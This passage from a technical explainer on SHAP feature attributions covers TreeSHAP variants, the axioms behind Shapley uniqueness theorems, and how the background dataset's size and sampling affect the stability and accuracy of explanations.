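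*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) proves that the dependence on tree structure can persist however much data the user has. The example with two yes/no features shows why. Its frequencies are already exact, so adding rows would not change any of the four sets of values. In simulations with two features and a correlation of only 0.3, the error of path-dependent TreeSHAP relative to the marginal values did not shrink as the sample grew.

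They also compared the path-following calculation with a full marginal one on 96 benchmark datasets, measuring the average size of the individual feature effects and interaction effects that Shapley values add together. Among the leading components, differences of more than 30% occurred in 33 datasets. Using a random sample of 100 rows for the marginal calculation caused differences that large in only 9. The shortcut was thus a bigger source of error than a small background dataset, at least for users who want marginal values.

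There is also evidence against using TreeSHAP for conditional values. Frye and colleagues explained a forest that predicts from ten yes/no features whether a person has used LSD. With such simple features, they could estimate the conditional averages directly from the data. They also trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The conditional values agreed with these gains. TreeSHAP's values were closer to the marginal ones, but larger for the most predictive feature and somewhat smaller for the rest. Frye and colleagues attribute this to the way tree-growing algorithms tend to test the most predictive features first. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls the underlying flaw the "path dependency problem".

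In the small example, the tree that tests x₁ first records that half of the rows have x₁ = 1 and that 60% of those have x₂ = 1. It does not split the other rows, so it does not record how many of them have x₂ = 1. Without that number, one cannot calculate the overall frequency of x₂ = 1, which the marginal rule needs, or the frequency of x₁ = 1 among rows with x₂ = 1, which the conditional rule needs.

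Symmetric trees, which use the same test at every split on a level, do record all four frequencies. CatBoost, a tree-building library, grows such trees by default, and Filom and colleagues use the stored counts to compute exact marginal values for the whole training set without going back to the data. For other trees, the user has to supply rows of data. The second version of TreeSHAP, called interventional, uses these rows to compute marginal values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions disagree whenever features are correlated.

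The path-dependent version used to have a large speed advantage. In a test by Liu and colleagues that explained 8,000 rows and used the same rows as background, it took 0.09 seconds, while interventional TreeSHAP took 295 seconds. Their algorithm, FastPD, computed the marginal values in 1.3 seconds by processing the background rows once and reusing the counts.

Software defaults often determine which version an analyst uses. According to Filom and colleagues, the SHAP package used the interventional version by default in 2023. Liu and colleagues note that the tree libraries XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent version. Two analysts can therefore both report "TreeSHAP values" for the same prediction of the same model and name different features as the main reason.

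## What the uniqueness theorems settle

Every version of the Shapley value described so far satisfies Shapley's axioms for its own value function. Researchers often justify the version they use by citing Shapley's 1953 theorem, as Sundararajan and Najmi observe. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A fair attribution must satisfy efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity.
2. Only the Shapley value satisfies these axioms.
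3. SHAP computes Shapley values.
4. SHAP is therefore the only fair attribution.

Step 2 is Shapley's theorem, which concerns the value function v. Step 1 sounds right because readers take it to be about the model f. The argument therefore works only if each axiom for v guarantees the matching property for f, and whether it does depends on the reference. Under the conditional rule, for example, a feature that the model ignores can still receive credit.

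Step 3 is also imprecise, because "SHAP" covers several methods. One of them, Deep SHAP, applies the Shapley value to a neural network layer by layer, so its attributions can depend on how the function is implemented. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the model x₁x₂x₃, with an explained input of all ones and a reference of all zeros. The features get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the program multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first. Applying the Shapley value to the whole function gives 1/3 each. Path-dependent TreeSHAP can also give different values for two trees that make identical predictions. Both methods violate implementation invariance, the requirement that attributions depend only on the function a model computes. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, list this requirement as a separate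 axiom.

### The axioms applied to the model

Gevaert and Saeys restate several of the game axioms, including dummy and symmetry, as "functional axioms" about the model. A dummy feature should get zero. If swapping two features never changes the model's output, and the explained input has the same value for both, they should get equal credit. One can read linearity as a condition on the model too: the attributions for a sum of two models should be the sums of their separate attributions. Each reference meets these conditions to a different extent:

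| Reference | Efficiency | Linearity | Dummy | Symmetry guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single point | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the reference has the same value for both features |
| Uniform | Yes | Yes | Yes | If both features have the same range |
| Product | Yes | Yes | Yes | If both features have the same distribution |
| Data | Yes | Yes | Yes | If swapping the two columns leaves the joint distribution unchanged |
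| Conditional | Yes | Yes | No | If swapping the two columns leaves the joint distribution unchanged |

Efficiency holds for every baseline or background distribution, although the total that the Shapley values sum to changes with v(none). Symmetry always comes with a condition. Sundararajan and Najmi include the condition in the axiom, which for a single reference point applies only to features with equal reference values. Gevaert and Saeys leave it out, so under their version of the axiom even a single reference point can violate symmetry. For example, the Shapley values for the model x₁ + x₂ are x₁ − r₁ and x₂ − r₂. If x₁ = x₂, these differ whenever r₁ and r₂ differ.

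This failure can also occur when the features are independent. Sundararajan and Najmi take the model f = x + y, where x and y are independent and each equals 1 or 2. Feature x equals 2 with probability p, and y equals 2 with probability q. The explained input is (2, 2). The average of x is 1 + p, so x gets 2 − (1 + p) = 1 − p, and y gets 1 − q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the values are 0.1 and 0.5, although the model adds the two features in the same way. The uniform rule would give 0.5 to each.

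Nine in ten people share this person's value of x, so x does little to set the person apart. Attributions of 0.1 and 0.5 are therefore fair for explaining how this person differs from others, but they would mislead someone checking whether the model treats its inputs equally.

Gevaert and Saeys propose another axiom, for features that enter the model as separate terms. The attribution for such a feature should depend only on its own value. All the rules except the conditional one satisfy this. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ and the features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional value of the first feature is

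$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}(x_1 - x_2)$$

At ρ = 0.9, a person with x₁ = 1 gets a value of 1 for x₁ if x₂ is also 1, but only 0.1 if x₂ is 3. Gevaert and Saeys present the functional axioms as descriptions of what a method guarantees, not as grounds for rejecting methods that give such results, since some users want to credit features that act only through their correlation with others.

### A disputed failure of linearity

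The table's entry for linearity under the conditional rule contradicts Sundararajan and Najmi, who report that conditional values fail this axiom. Their evidence uses the data from their y² example, in which x received half the credit although the model ignored it. The explained input is (5, 5), and nearly all other rows are (1, 1) or (1, 2). They explain the model y² using only the feature y and the model x using only the feature x, then explain the sum of the two models using both features.

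| Model | Features in the calculation | Value for x | Value for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| y² | y | none | 22.5 |
| x | x | 4 | none |
| y² + x | x and y | 13.25 | 13.25 |
| y² | x and y | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| x | x and y | 2 | 2 |

In the first three rows, y gets 22.5 from one model and nothing from the other, but 13.25 from their sum. This doesn't violate the linearity axiom, which applies only to games with the same players, because the set of players changes between these rows. When both features are kept throughout, y's values for the two models, 11.25 and 2, add up to its 13.25 for the sum, and linearity holds for both features.

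It holds in general because a conditional average of a sum is the sum of the conditional averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[af(X)+bg(X)\mid X_S=x_S] = a\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S] + b\,\mathbb{E}[g(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

Each coalition's value is therefore linear in the model, and so are the Shapley values. Gevaert and Saeys also list conditional feature removal as linear.

The dummy axiom still fails, since x gets 11.25 for a model that ignores it. An analyst could avoid this by leaving out every feature that a model does not use, but that step broke linearity. For correlated features, then, the choice of players determines which of the two axioms fails. This choice matters in practice for forests, whose prediction is an average over trees. Sundararajan and Najmi report large failures of linearity on their diabetes data with only two small trees. Explaining each tree with only the features it tests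 would produce such failures, and keeping the full list of features for every tree would prevent them.

### A uniqueness theorem for baseline Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi try to repair the fairness argument by stating the axioms directly for f. The original four axioms are then too weak to determine a single method, because a player is either in or out of a coalition, but an income can take many values between the reference and the applicant's own. For such features, infinitely many attribution methods satisfy all four axioms, including Integrated Gradients, the slope-based method described earlier.

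They add two axioms from the economics of cost-sharing, where x_i is the amount that customer i demands and f is the cost of serving everyone:

- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's unit or zero point leaves the attributions the same, provided the model, the explained input and the reference all change together.
- Demand monotonicity: if the model's output never falls when feature i rises, then raising xᵢ in the explained input must not lower feature i's attribution.

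Conditional values satisfy the first but not the second. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is 100x + y and the data consist of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal numbers. For the input (1, 0), y's value is about 16.1. Raising y to 1 increases the output from 100 to 101, but y's value falls to about −7.9. In both cases, most of y's value comes from its association with x, because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1.

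With the two additions, baseline Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity for every model, explained input and reference point. The theorem requires some technical conditions, such as a limit on how steep the model can be. Sundararajan and Najmi omit efficiency from their final list, although the cost-sharing theorem they rely on includes it.

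Demand monotonicity rules out Integrated Gradients. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two features, x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and x₂ = 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller feature, so x₁ gets 0.9 when its value is 0.9 but nothing when its value rises to 5. For the same increase in x₁, its baseline Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

Adding a different axiom would have selected Integrated Gradients instead. Proportionality requires credit to be proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on their sum and the reference is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. The baseline Shapley values are 170 and 46, which violate the axiom. Uniqueness is always relative to a list of axioms, and the same method can be unique under several lists, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated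 Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) illustrates.

### From attribution to cost-sharing

The proof turns any attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems. Each has a zero reference, non-negative demands, and a cost that never falls when demand rises. The original loan example shows the steps. The score is 0.5 × income + 4 × years employed, the applicant is (40, 3), and the reference is the applicant who just passed, (60, 4).

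1. Measure each feature by its distance from the reference. Let u be the shortfall in income and w the shortfall in years. The applicant becomes (20, 1), the reference becomes (0, 0) and the score becomes 46 − 0.5u − 4w. By affine scale invariance, the attributions stay the same.
2. This score falls as the shortfalls grow, so add 4u + 4w to it. The result, 46 + 3.5u, never falls, and neither does 4u + 4w. Both are now valid cost functions.
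3. By linearity, the attributions for the score are those for 46 + 3.5u minus those for 4u + 4w. The first pair is (70, 0) and the second is (80, 4), so the difference is (−10, −4).

These are the values calculated earlier for this reference. The last step in the general proof is a theorem from Friedman and Moulin's *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*. Any method that satisfies linearity, dummy, scale invariance and demand monotonicity must average over orders of arrival, with any weights on the orders. Symmetry then makes the weights equal. This fixes the shares in both cost-sharing problems, and therefore the difference between the shares.

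Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in the reduction. Cost-sharing theorems allow only non-negative shares, because extra demand cannot lower the total cost. The reduction uses two axioms, linearity and affine scale invariance, which do not ensure the same for attributions. For a model with one feature, a method that reports f(r) − f(x), the change in output with the wrong sign, satisfies both axioms. It gives −1 when the output rises from 0 to 1, which no cost-sharing method could do.

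Their remedy is another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get a negative value if the output never falls as features move from the reference towards the explained input. Baseline Shapley values satisfy it because, under that condition, every feature's contribution to every coalition is at least zero.

Lundstrom and colleagues made this criticism of the matching theorem for Integrated Gradients, but the proof for baseline Shapley values uses the same step. The wrong-sign method shows that the published proof is incomplete, and the extra axiom completes it. The method does not disprove the baseline Shapley theorem, because it violates efficiency and demand monotonicity.

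### The reference as an input to the theorem

Even a complete proof leaves the choice of reference open, because none of the axioms ranks one reference above another. The user supplies the model, the input to be explained and the reference point, and the theorem applies to that combination. In the loan example, three references gave three different pairs of attributions, and each pair is the only one that satisfies the axioms for its reference. Affine scale invariance is the only axiom that involves changing the reference, and it only converts the reference to new units.

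The same holds for averages over references. Gevaert and Saeys point out that changing how a method removes features need not affect which game axioms it satisfies, and that this is why uniqueness is lost.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) takes a more direct approach by placing axioms on the value function. One requires that a feature have no effect on v if it affects neither the model's output nor the density of the data, meaning how common an input is. The axioms together permit a single value function, Joint Baseline Shapley, which Gevaert and Saeys write as the model's output for a hybrid input multiplied by that input's density:

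$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})\;p(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

For the men-only hiring model with (0, 0) as the reference, this gives v(none) = 0, v(male) = 0.4, v(lifter) = 0 and v(both) = 0.5. Sex gets 0.45 and lifting gets 0.05. Impossible hybrids now contribute nothing, but lifting gets credit even though the model doesn't use it, because men who lift well are more common in this pool than men who don't. The credits add up to 0.5 instead of the model's output of 1. The reference also still matters, since changing it to (1, 0) gives sex 0 and lifting 0.1.

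### Lundberg and Lee's shorter list of axioms

Lundberg and Lee based their 2017 case for SHAP on a different uniqueness theorem, which assumes three properties. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency. Missingness requires a value of zero for any feature missing from the explained input. Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition under one model as under another, its value is at least as large under the first model.

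The game theorist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a condition equivalent to consistency. Lundberg and Lee later claimed that symmetry was redundant because consistency implied it.

Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with the model x₁x₂x₃ and an explained input of all ones. In the data, the features are independent and rarely equal 1, so v stays close to zero until all three are present. The Shapley values are about 1/3 each. A method that adds the features in the fixed order x₁, x₂, x₃ and credits each with what it adds gives almost nothing to the first two and almost everything to the third. This method satisfies all three properties. It is consistent because a feature's credit is what it adds to one particular coalition, and that amount cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every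 coalition. Without symmetry, Friedman and Moulin's axioms also permit fixed orders, among other methods.

Van Batenburg shows other problems with the claim in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a mathematics thesis at the University of Amsterdam. Restoring symmetry in its usual form causes a contradiction when a feature is missing from the explained input. Suppose feature 2 is missing, each feature alone is worth 1, and the empty coalition is worth 0. Missingness assigns feature 2 a value of zero, and symmetry then assigns feature 1 the same value, but local accuracy requires the two values to sum to 1.

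The attributions from Lundberg and Lee's printed formula also don't sum to the correct total in such cases, because its weights count missing features as players. In van Batenburg's example with two present features and one missing, the present features each get 1/2 instead of 1.

Van Batenburg repairs the theorem by applying symmetry and consistency only to the features present in the explained input. Together with local accuracy and missingness, these restricted axioms uniquely determine the Shapley value with corrected weights. The proof subtracts the empty coalition's value to turn the model's outputs into a game, then applies Young's theorem. When no feature is missing from the explained input, the corrected formula is the ordinary one, so the repair changes the justification for SHAP but not the numbers. The repaired theorem also assumes a fixed rule for turning each coalition into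 an input, such as blacking out the absent parts of an image, and does not determine which rule to use.

Consistency, like dummy, is easy to misread as a property of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi show that a feature's attribution can shrink when the model responds more strongly to that feature everywhere, even if the features are independent. Suppose x takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the explained value is 2. In the model √x + y, the attribution to x is √2 minus the average of √x, or about 0.032. In the model x + y, the slope for x is steeper at every point from 1 upwards, but the attribution to x is 2 minus the average of x, which is also 2, so it is 0.

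This problem arises because some references lie below 2 and others above, so their contributions partly cancel. A single reference cannot cause it, because a steeper slope always increases the size of the difference between two fixed values.

### When the rules agree

Since the axioms do not choose between the rules, it helps to know when the choice makes no difference. The main cases are these:

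| Condition | Rules that give the same Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Independent features, any model | Product, data, conditional |
| Independent features, each uniformly distributed, any model | Uniform, product, data, conditional |
| Model is a sum of one-feature terms, any correlations | Product, data |
| Linear model, any correlations | Product, data, single point at the mean |
| Linear model, independent features | Product, data, conditional, single point at the mean |

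The first row follows because, with independent features, the present values carry no information about the absent ones. In the third row, correlations between absent features have no effect because each feature contributes a separate average.

These conditions rarely hold in credit scoring, because income, debt and credit limits tend to be correlated and many lenders use tree-based models. Someone who assumes independence to simplify the calculation is therefore also choosing the marginal values over the conditional ones.

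Sundararajan and Najmi also show that any set of baseline Shapley values is the limit of conditional values for an artificial distribution. In this distribution, each feature independently takes its explained value with a tiny probability ε and its reference value otherwise. Given the present features, the absent ones then almost certainly have their reference values. Using a single reference point therefore amounts to making an extreme assumption about the population. For the male-lifter model with the reference (0, 0), setting ε = 0.01 gives each feature a conditional value of 0.49995, compared with a baseline value of 0.5.

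Even when the rules agree, the values still depend on the population. In the x + y example, the model is linear and the features are independent, so the product, data and conditional rules and the mean reference all give x a Shapley value of 1 − p and y a Shapley value of 1 − q. If x = 2 became less common and p fell from 0.9 to 0.3, x's Shapley value for the same person would rise from 0.1 to 0.7 under all four.

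## The background dataset: how many rows and how they are drawn

The calculations so far used the exact probabilities of each reference distribution. Software instead approximates the distribution with a set of rows called the background dataset, often a random sample of about 100 training rows. A different sample can give different Shapley values even if the model, the person and the rule for absent features stay the same.

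### Sampling error and a change of target

In the hiring example, sex has a value of 0.5 under the male-lifter model when the baseline is any woman in the pool, none of whom lifts well, and 0 when it is any man. Under the data rule, the value for sex is therefore half the share of women in the background, or 0.05 for the whole pool. A random background of 100 applicants might contain 7 women and give 0.035, or 13 women and give 0.065. Both estimate the whole-pool value of 0.05, and larger samples would usually come closer.

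Suppose the analyst instead draws the rows from last month's applicants, 30% of whom were women, again with no good lifters among them. As the sample grows, the value for sex approaches 0.15. Adding more of these rows will not bring it back to 0.05, because the analyst has changed the population and therefore the quantity being estimated. A confidence interval measures sampling error but does not account for a change of population. Whoever picks the rows can therefore change how much a sensitive feature seems to matter.

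### A confidence interval for a Shapley value

Under the uniform, product and data rules, a Shapley value is the average of the values computed against single references. Estimating it is therefore like estimating any other average from a sample. The program draws N references r₁, …, r_N independently, computes feature i's value against each one, and averages the results:

$$\bar\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\phi_i(v_{r_k})$$

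Let σ² be the variance of the single-reference values. The variances of independent draws add up, and dividing a sum by N divides its variance by N²:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\phi_i) = \frac{N\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

The standard deviation of the average is therefore σ/√N. When N is large, the average is approximately normally distributed, so it falls within 1.96 of these standard deviations of the true value in about 95% of samples. Replacing the unknown σ with the sample's standard deviation, SD, gives the 95% confidence interval:

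$$\bar\phi_i \pm \frac{1.96\cdot SD}{\sqrt N}$$

Merrick and Taly recommend this interval because it needs no further Shapley calculations, provided the program has kept the value for each reference.

For the hired man, the single-reference values for sex have a standard deviation of 0.15, so 100 rows give a margin of ±0.03 around 0.05. The values for lifting have a standard deviation of 0.47, which gives ±0.09 around 0.45.

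The bicycle-rental model needs far more rows. With 100 random references, Merrick and Taly obtained an average of −10 rentals for the hour of day, with an interval from −36 to 15. This sample cannot show whether 9 p.m. raises or lowers the prediction. The margin of about 25.5 implies a standard deviation of 25.5 × √100 / 1.96, or about 130 rentals, from which the formula gives the margin for other sample sizes:

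| Background rows | Margin for hour of day |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±81 |
| 100 | ±25 |
| 1,000 | ±8 |
| 10,000 | ±2.5 |
| 65,000 | ±1 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many rows. Merrick and Taly's test data cover the hours of 2012, and that year had only 8,784 hours, so the dataset could not supply 65,000 rows. Using the full test set narrowed the interval for hour to between 0.0 and 5.1. The interval for working day narrowed from between −1 and 12 with 100 rows to between 0.6 and 2.0. The two intervals still overlap, so they do not show which feature has the larger average.

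The standard deviation for hour is large because its values are strongly positive against quiet hours and strongly negative against busy ones. The differences between the averages of the five reference groups alone produce a standard deviation of about 117. The overall average is small compared with this spread, so even its sign is hard to estimate.

The interval from 0.0 to 5.1 matters if the recorded hours of 2012 are treated as a sample from a wider population, such as hours in general. Comparing 9 p.m. on that day in May with only the recorded hours involves no sampling error if the average covers all of them.

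Small samples can also make the interval misleadingly narrow. A random sample of ten applicants from the hiring pool includes no women about 35% of the time. Sex then gets a value of zero against every reference, and the interval is 0 ± 0. With 100 applicants, this almost never happens, but a sample can still miss rarer groups. In the census example, about 12% of random 100-row samples would include none of the 2.1% of references against which education had its largest effect.

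Ranking two features requires a separate calculation, because the errors in their values come from the same rows. The analyst can subtract one feature's value from the other's for each reference row and apply the formula to the differences. In the hiring example, the value for lifting minus the value for sex equals the share of the background made up of men who cannot lift. That share is never negative, so lifting never ranks below sex, even in a sample too small to estimate either value well. A ranking is unstable when the average difference is small compared with its margin of error.

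### Sampling coalitions as well as rows

With many features, software samples coalitions as well as references. Merrick and Taly show how one confidence interval can cover the error from both. For each reference, the program independently draws random orders in which to add the features. This gives a noisy but unbiased value for each reference, and the same formula applies to these values.

Let τ² be the average variance that comes from using a single random order, and suppose the program uses k orders for each reference. The variance of the final average is

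$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{\tau^2}{k}\right) = \frac{k\sigma^2+\tau^2}{Nk}$$

The amount of computation depends on Nk, where N is the number of references and k is the number of feature orders used for each. For a fixed Nk, the variance is smallest at k = 1, so one order for each of 1,000 references gives a lower variance than ten orders for each of 100.

Kernel SHAP chooses one set of coalitions and evaluates each of them on every background row, so adding rows does not remove the error from the choice of coalitions. Merrick and Taly knew of no proof that its regression is unbiased when it uses only a sample of coalitions, although they found no sign of bias in their tests.

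Coalition sampling can change an explanation even when the background stays the same. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one case from a dataset of dry beans, with identical inputs and 200 coalitions per run. Each run selected four features, and the selections scored 0.74 on a measure of overlap, where 1 means every run selected the same four.

Kelodjou and colleagues trace the instability to how Kernel SHAP selects coalitions. They sort coalitions into layers by how many features are present or absent. With 15 features, layer 1 contains the 30 coalitions with exactly one feature present or exactly one absent, layer 2 contains 210 and layer 3 contains 910. Given a budget of 1,200 coalitions, Kernel SHAP includes all of the first two layers and draws the remaining 960 at random from the other layers. Their version also includes all of layer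 3 and draws only 50 at random, all from layer 4. A budget of exactly 240 covers the first two layers with no random draws, so every run gives the same result for a given background. That result is still an approximation, because it ignores the other coalitions.

### An early test on hospital data

SHAP's documentation suggested 100 random training rows as an adequate background, but published studies used various sizes. In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the size mattered, using 44,918 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. They trained a three-layer neural network on 70% of the admissions to predict whether the patient would die, and explained its predictions for the other 30% with the SHAP package's explainer for neural networks. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows,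 they drew 100 random backgrounds from the training data.

They measured how much the size of each variable's SHAP value varied across the 100 backgrounds. They also ranked the variables by their total absolute SHAP values over all explained patients and compared the rankings in pairs. The first column of results below gives the sum of the variances they report for 21 variables.

| Background rows | Total variance | Agreement in exact order | Agreement in quarter of the ranking |
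|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,657 | 0.432 | 0.868 |
| 500 | 256 | 0.557 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 0.644 | 0.924 |

Using ten times as many rows reduced the total variance about 13-fold, roughly in line with the tenfold reduction the formula predicts. The size of the reduction varied by variable. The variance for age fell from 153 to 11, while that for heart rate fell only from 27 to 5.

A ranking can look reliable on one agreement score and unreliable on the other because the two scores measure different things. The score for exact order, adapted from a measure of translation quality called BLEU, depends on whether neighboring variables in one ranking are also neighbors in the other. It uses fourth roots, so a quarter of the ranking in which only half the neighboring pairs match still scores 0.84. On such a lenient scale, 0.644 is low. The other score depends only on whether each quarter of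 the ranking contains the same variables, and it was already high with 100 rows. A background of 100 rows may therefore be enough to identify a group of important variables but not to put them in order.

By both scores, the top and bottom quarters were more stable than the middle two. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably than the others. The scoring method may explain part of this pattern, because a variable can leave a middle quarter in either direction but can leave the top quarter only by moving down.

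The study recommends using as large a background dataset as possible, even the whole training set. Since computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows, it suggests timing a trial with 100 rows to estimate how many are feasible. The study covers only one dataset and one type of model. Its feature rankings also combine thousands of patients, so they don't show how stable the ranking is for one person, which is what a declined applicant needs to know.

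### Five explanations of the same person

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied individual rankings on four datasets. They trained five kinds of model on each dataset: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, a standard neural network and FT-Transformer (a neural network designed for tables). They explained every test case five times, each time with a different background of 100 rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

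These are the results for FT-Transformer with Kernel SHAP and randomly drawn backgrounds:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs with different leading features | Pairs with different top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | not given | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

Give Me Some Credit is a dataset for predicting whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments within two years. For 67.7% of its test cases, the five runs did not all agree on the leading feature. A lender that reported a single run could have given many of these borrowers a different main reason by drawing a new set of 100 rows.

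The Shapley values moved much less than the ranks. Only 6.7% of the borrowers fell seriously behind, so most predicted risks were probably low, leaving little to divide among the features. Hwang and colleagues suggest that small changes can then reorder features with similar values. This would also explain why confident predictions for these borrowers sometimes had less stable rankings than uncertain ones.

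A change in which feature ranks first may therefore mean only that two features were nearly tied. A reader could see this from their confidence intervals, but not from a letter that lists reasons in order.

A common way to measure how much Shapley values change is the straight-line distance between two sets of them. Hwang and colleagues compared these distances with a benchmark based on randomly generated attributions. The share of pairs whose distance exceeded the benchmark rounded to zero for every dataset and model. But the benchmark assumes that the sizes of the attributions add up to 0.4 in every case, so it is hard to exceed when predicted risks are low.

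The results changed a lot between runs for one applicant in the German Credit data, to whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk. In one run, the top three features were the amount of credit, existing credits and loan duration. In another, they were savings, checking account and credit history. Across the five runs, the value for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from second to eleventh. This applicant was an extreme case. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

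The top-three sets differed less often with larger backgrounds. For Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs that differed fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. The margin of error should have shrunk to a quarter of its size over that range, but rank disagreement can shrink at a different rate because it depends on how many features are nearly tied.

The improvement requires a lot of computation. Explaining 9,000 borrowers with 100 background rows and 1,024 coalitions requires about 922 million model evaluations, and one such run took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. At that rate, 1,600 rows would take 16 days.

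Hwang and colleagues attribute only part of the disagreement to the background, because their random seeds did not fully control coalition sampling. When they used the whole training set as the background, every run had the same rows, so the choice of rows could not cause disagreement. Disagreement on Diabetes then rounded to zero. Diabetes has eight features and only 256 coalitions, so Kernel SHAP could evaluate them all. On German Credit, the neural networks' top-three sets still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs, probably because Kernel SHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions of its 16 features.

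The Give Me Some Credit dataset has ten features and therefore 1,024 coalitions, and the budget covered all of them. The choice of background rows is thus the most likely explanation for the dataset's high disagreement.

They also kept the explainer's settings fixed and retrained the models with different random seeds. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed explanations more than redrawing the background did, while on the two large ones it changed them less. An applicant's explanation may therefore still change when the model is retrained, even if the background is stable.

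### Choosing rows to represent the data

Hwang and colleagues compared random sampling with three other ways of choosing the 100 rows.

Prediction-stratified sampling sorts the training rows by the model's output, divides them into five groups of equal size and draws 20 rows from each. This keeps high-risk and low-risk people in their usual proportions, but the sample can miss other differences. In the bicycle data, for example, stratifying by prediction would hardly separate two groups with average predictions of 131 and 128 rentals, yet the average Shapley value of hour was 31 with one group as the background and −57 with the other.

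K-means clustering divides the data into 100 groups of similar rows and represents each group by its center. Hwang and colleagues rounded each coordinate of a center to the nearest value that occurs for that feature in the data. The rounded center may still be a combination of values that no real row has.

Kernel thinning picks real rows that together resemble the full dataset. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, propose using it for explanations and call the approach "compress then explain", or CTE. The algorithm looks for a subset with a small maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the full data:

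$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{\|h\|\le 1}\left|\mathbb{E}_P[h(X)]-\mathbb{E}_Q[h(X)]\right|$$

P is the distribution of the full dataset and Q that of the subset. The chosen kernel determines a large family of functions, and h can be any member with norm at most 1. A small MMD means every such function has nearly the same average over the subset as over the full dataset.

A value function is also an average over the background. Baniecki and colleagues show that, when both datasets are smoothed by the kernel, replacing the full data with the subset changes v(S) by at most C × MMD, where C is the model's largest absolute output. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two coalition values, so its error is at most 2C × MMD. This worst-case limit is a reason to make the MMD small, but it does not determine how many rows a particular model needs.

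They therefore tested CTE on more than 50 datasets with four explanation methods. It often matched the accuracy of random sampling with a half to a third as many rows. Clustering with k-medoids, which picks an actual row as the center of each group, often gave larger errors.

CTE did not remove the rank changes that Hwang and colleagues had found. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0%. On the two small datasets, the share was slightly higher than with random sampling. These results are compatible with those of Baniecki and colleagues, because near-ties between features can still change order even if CTE makes 100 rows as informative as 200 or 300 random ones.

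### Stable results that miss the target

K-means produced much more consistent explanations than the other three methods. But when Hwang and colleagues compared the results with values computed from the full training set, k-means did worst on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Its average distance from the full-data values was 0.026 to 0.051, depending on the model, roughly three to eight times the distance for random sampling or CTE.

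The decision tree gives the clearest evidence, because the neural networks' outputs sometimes differed between the sampled and full-data runs. For the tree, the top three features differed from those for the full data in 89% of comparisons with k-means, 16% with CTE and 6% with random sampling.

Repeated runs cannot detect this problem. The expected squared error of an estimate is the sum of two parts:

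$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Random sampling has little or no bias under the data rule, and its variance falls as the number of rows grows. K-means has little variance, but its centers may differ systematically from the population. Rerunning an explanation reveals only the variance. With a fixed random seed or a constructed neutral background, the result repeats whether or not it is close to the intended value.

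Summarizing a background dataset can remove an entire group from it. Suppose an analyst summarizes the hiring pool with two k-means centers. The best split puts the men who lift well in one cluster and everybody who cannot lift in the other. The second cluster contains four men for every woman, so its center has a value of 0.8 for "male", which rounds to 1, and both centers are men. The average output of the male-lifter model is still 0.5, as in the full pool, but sex gets 0 instead of 0.05, and it gets 0 even in the men-only model.

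Using three centers would recover the three kinds of applicant exactly, but the result would still depend on their weights. Hwang and colleagues note that the SHAP package's Kernel SHAP weights each center by the size of its cluster, while its Permutation SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from random orders, gives all centers equal weight. For the male-lifter model, the two estimators would therefore give these values:

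| Treatment of the three centers | Male | Lifting | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by cluster size | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights | 0.167 | 0.50 | 0.667 |

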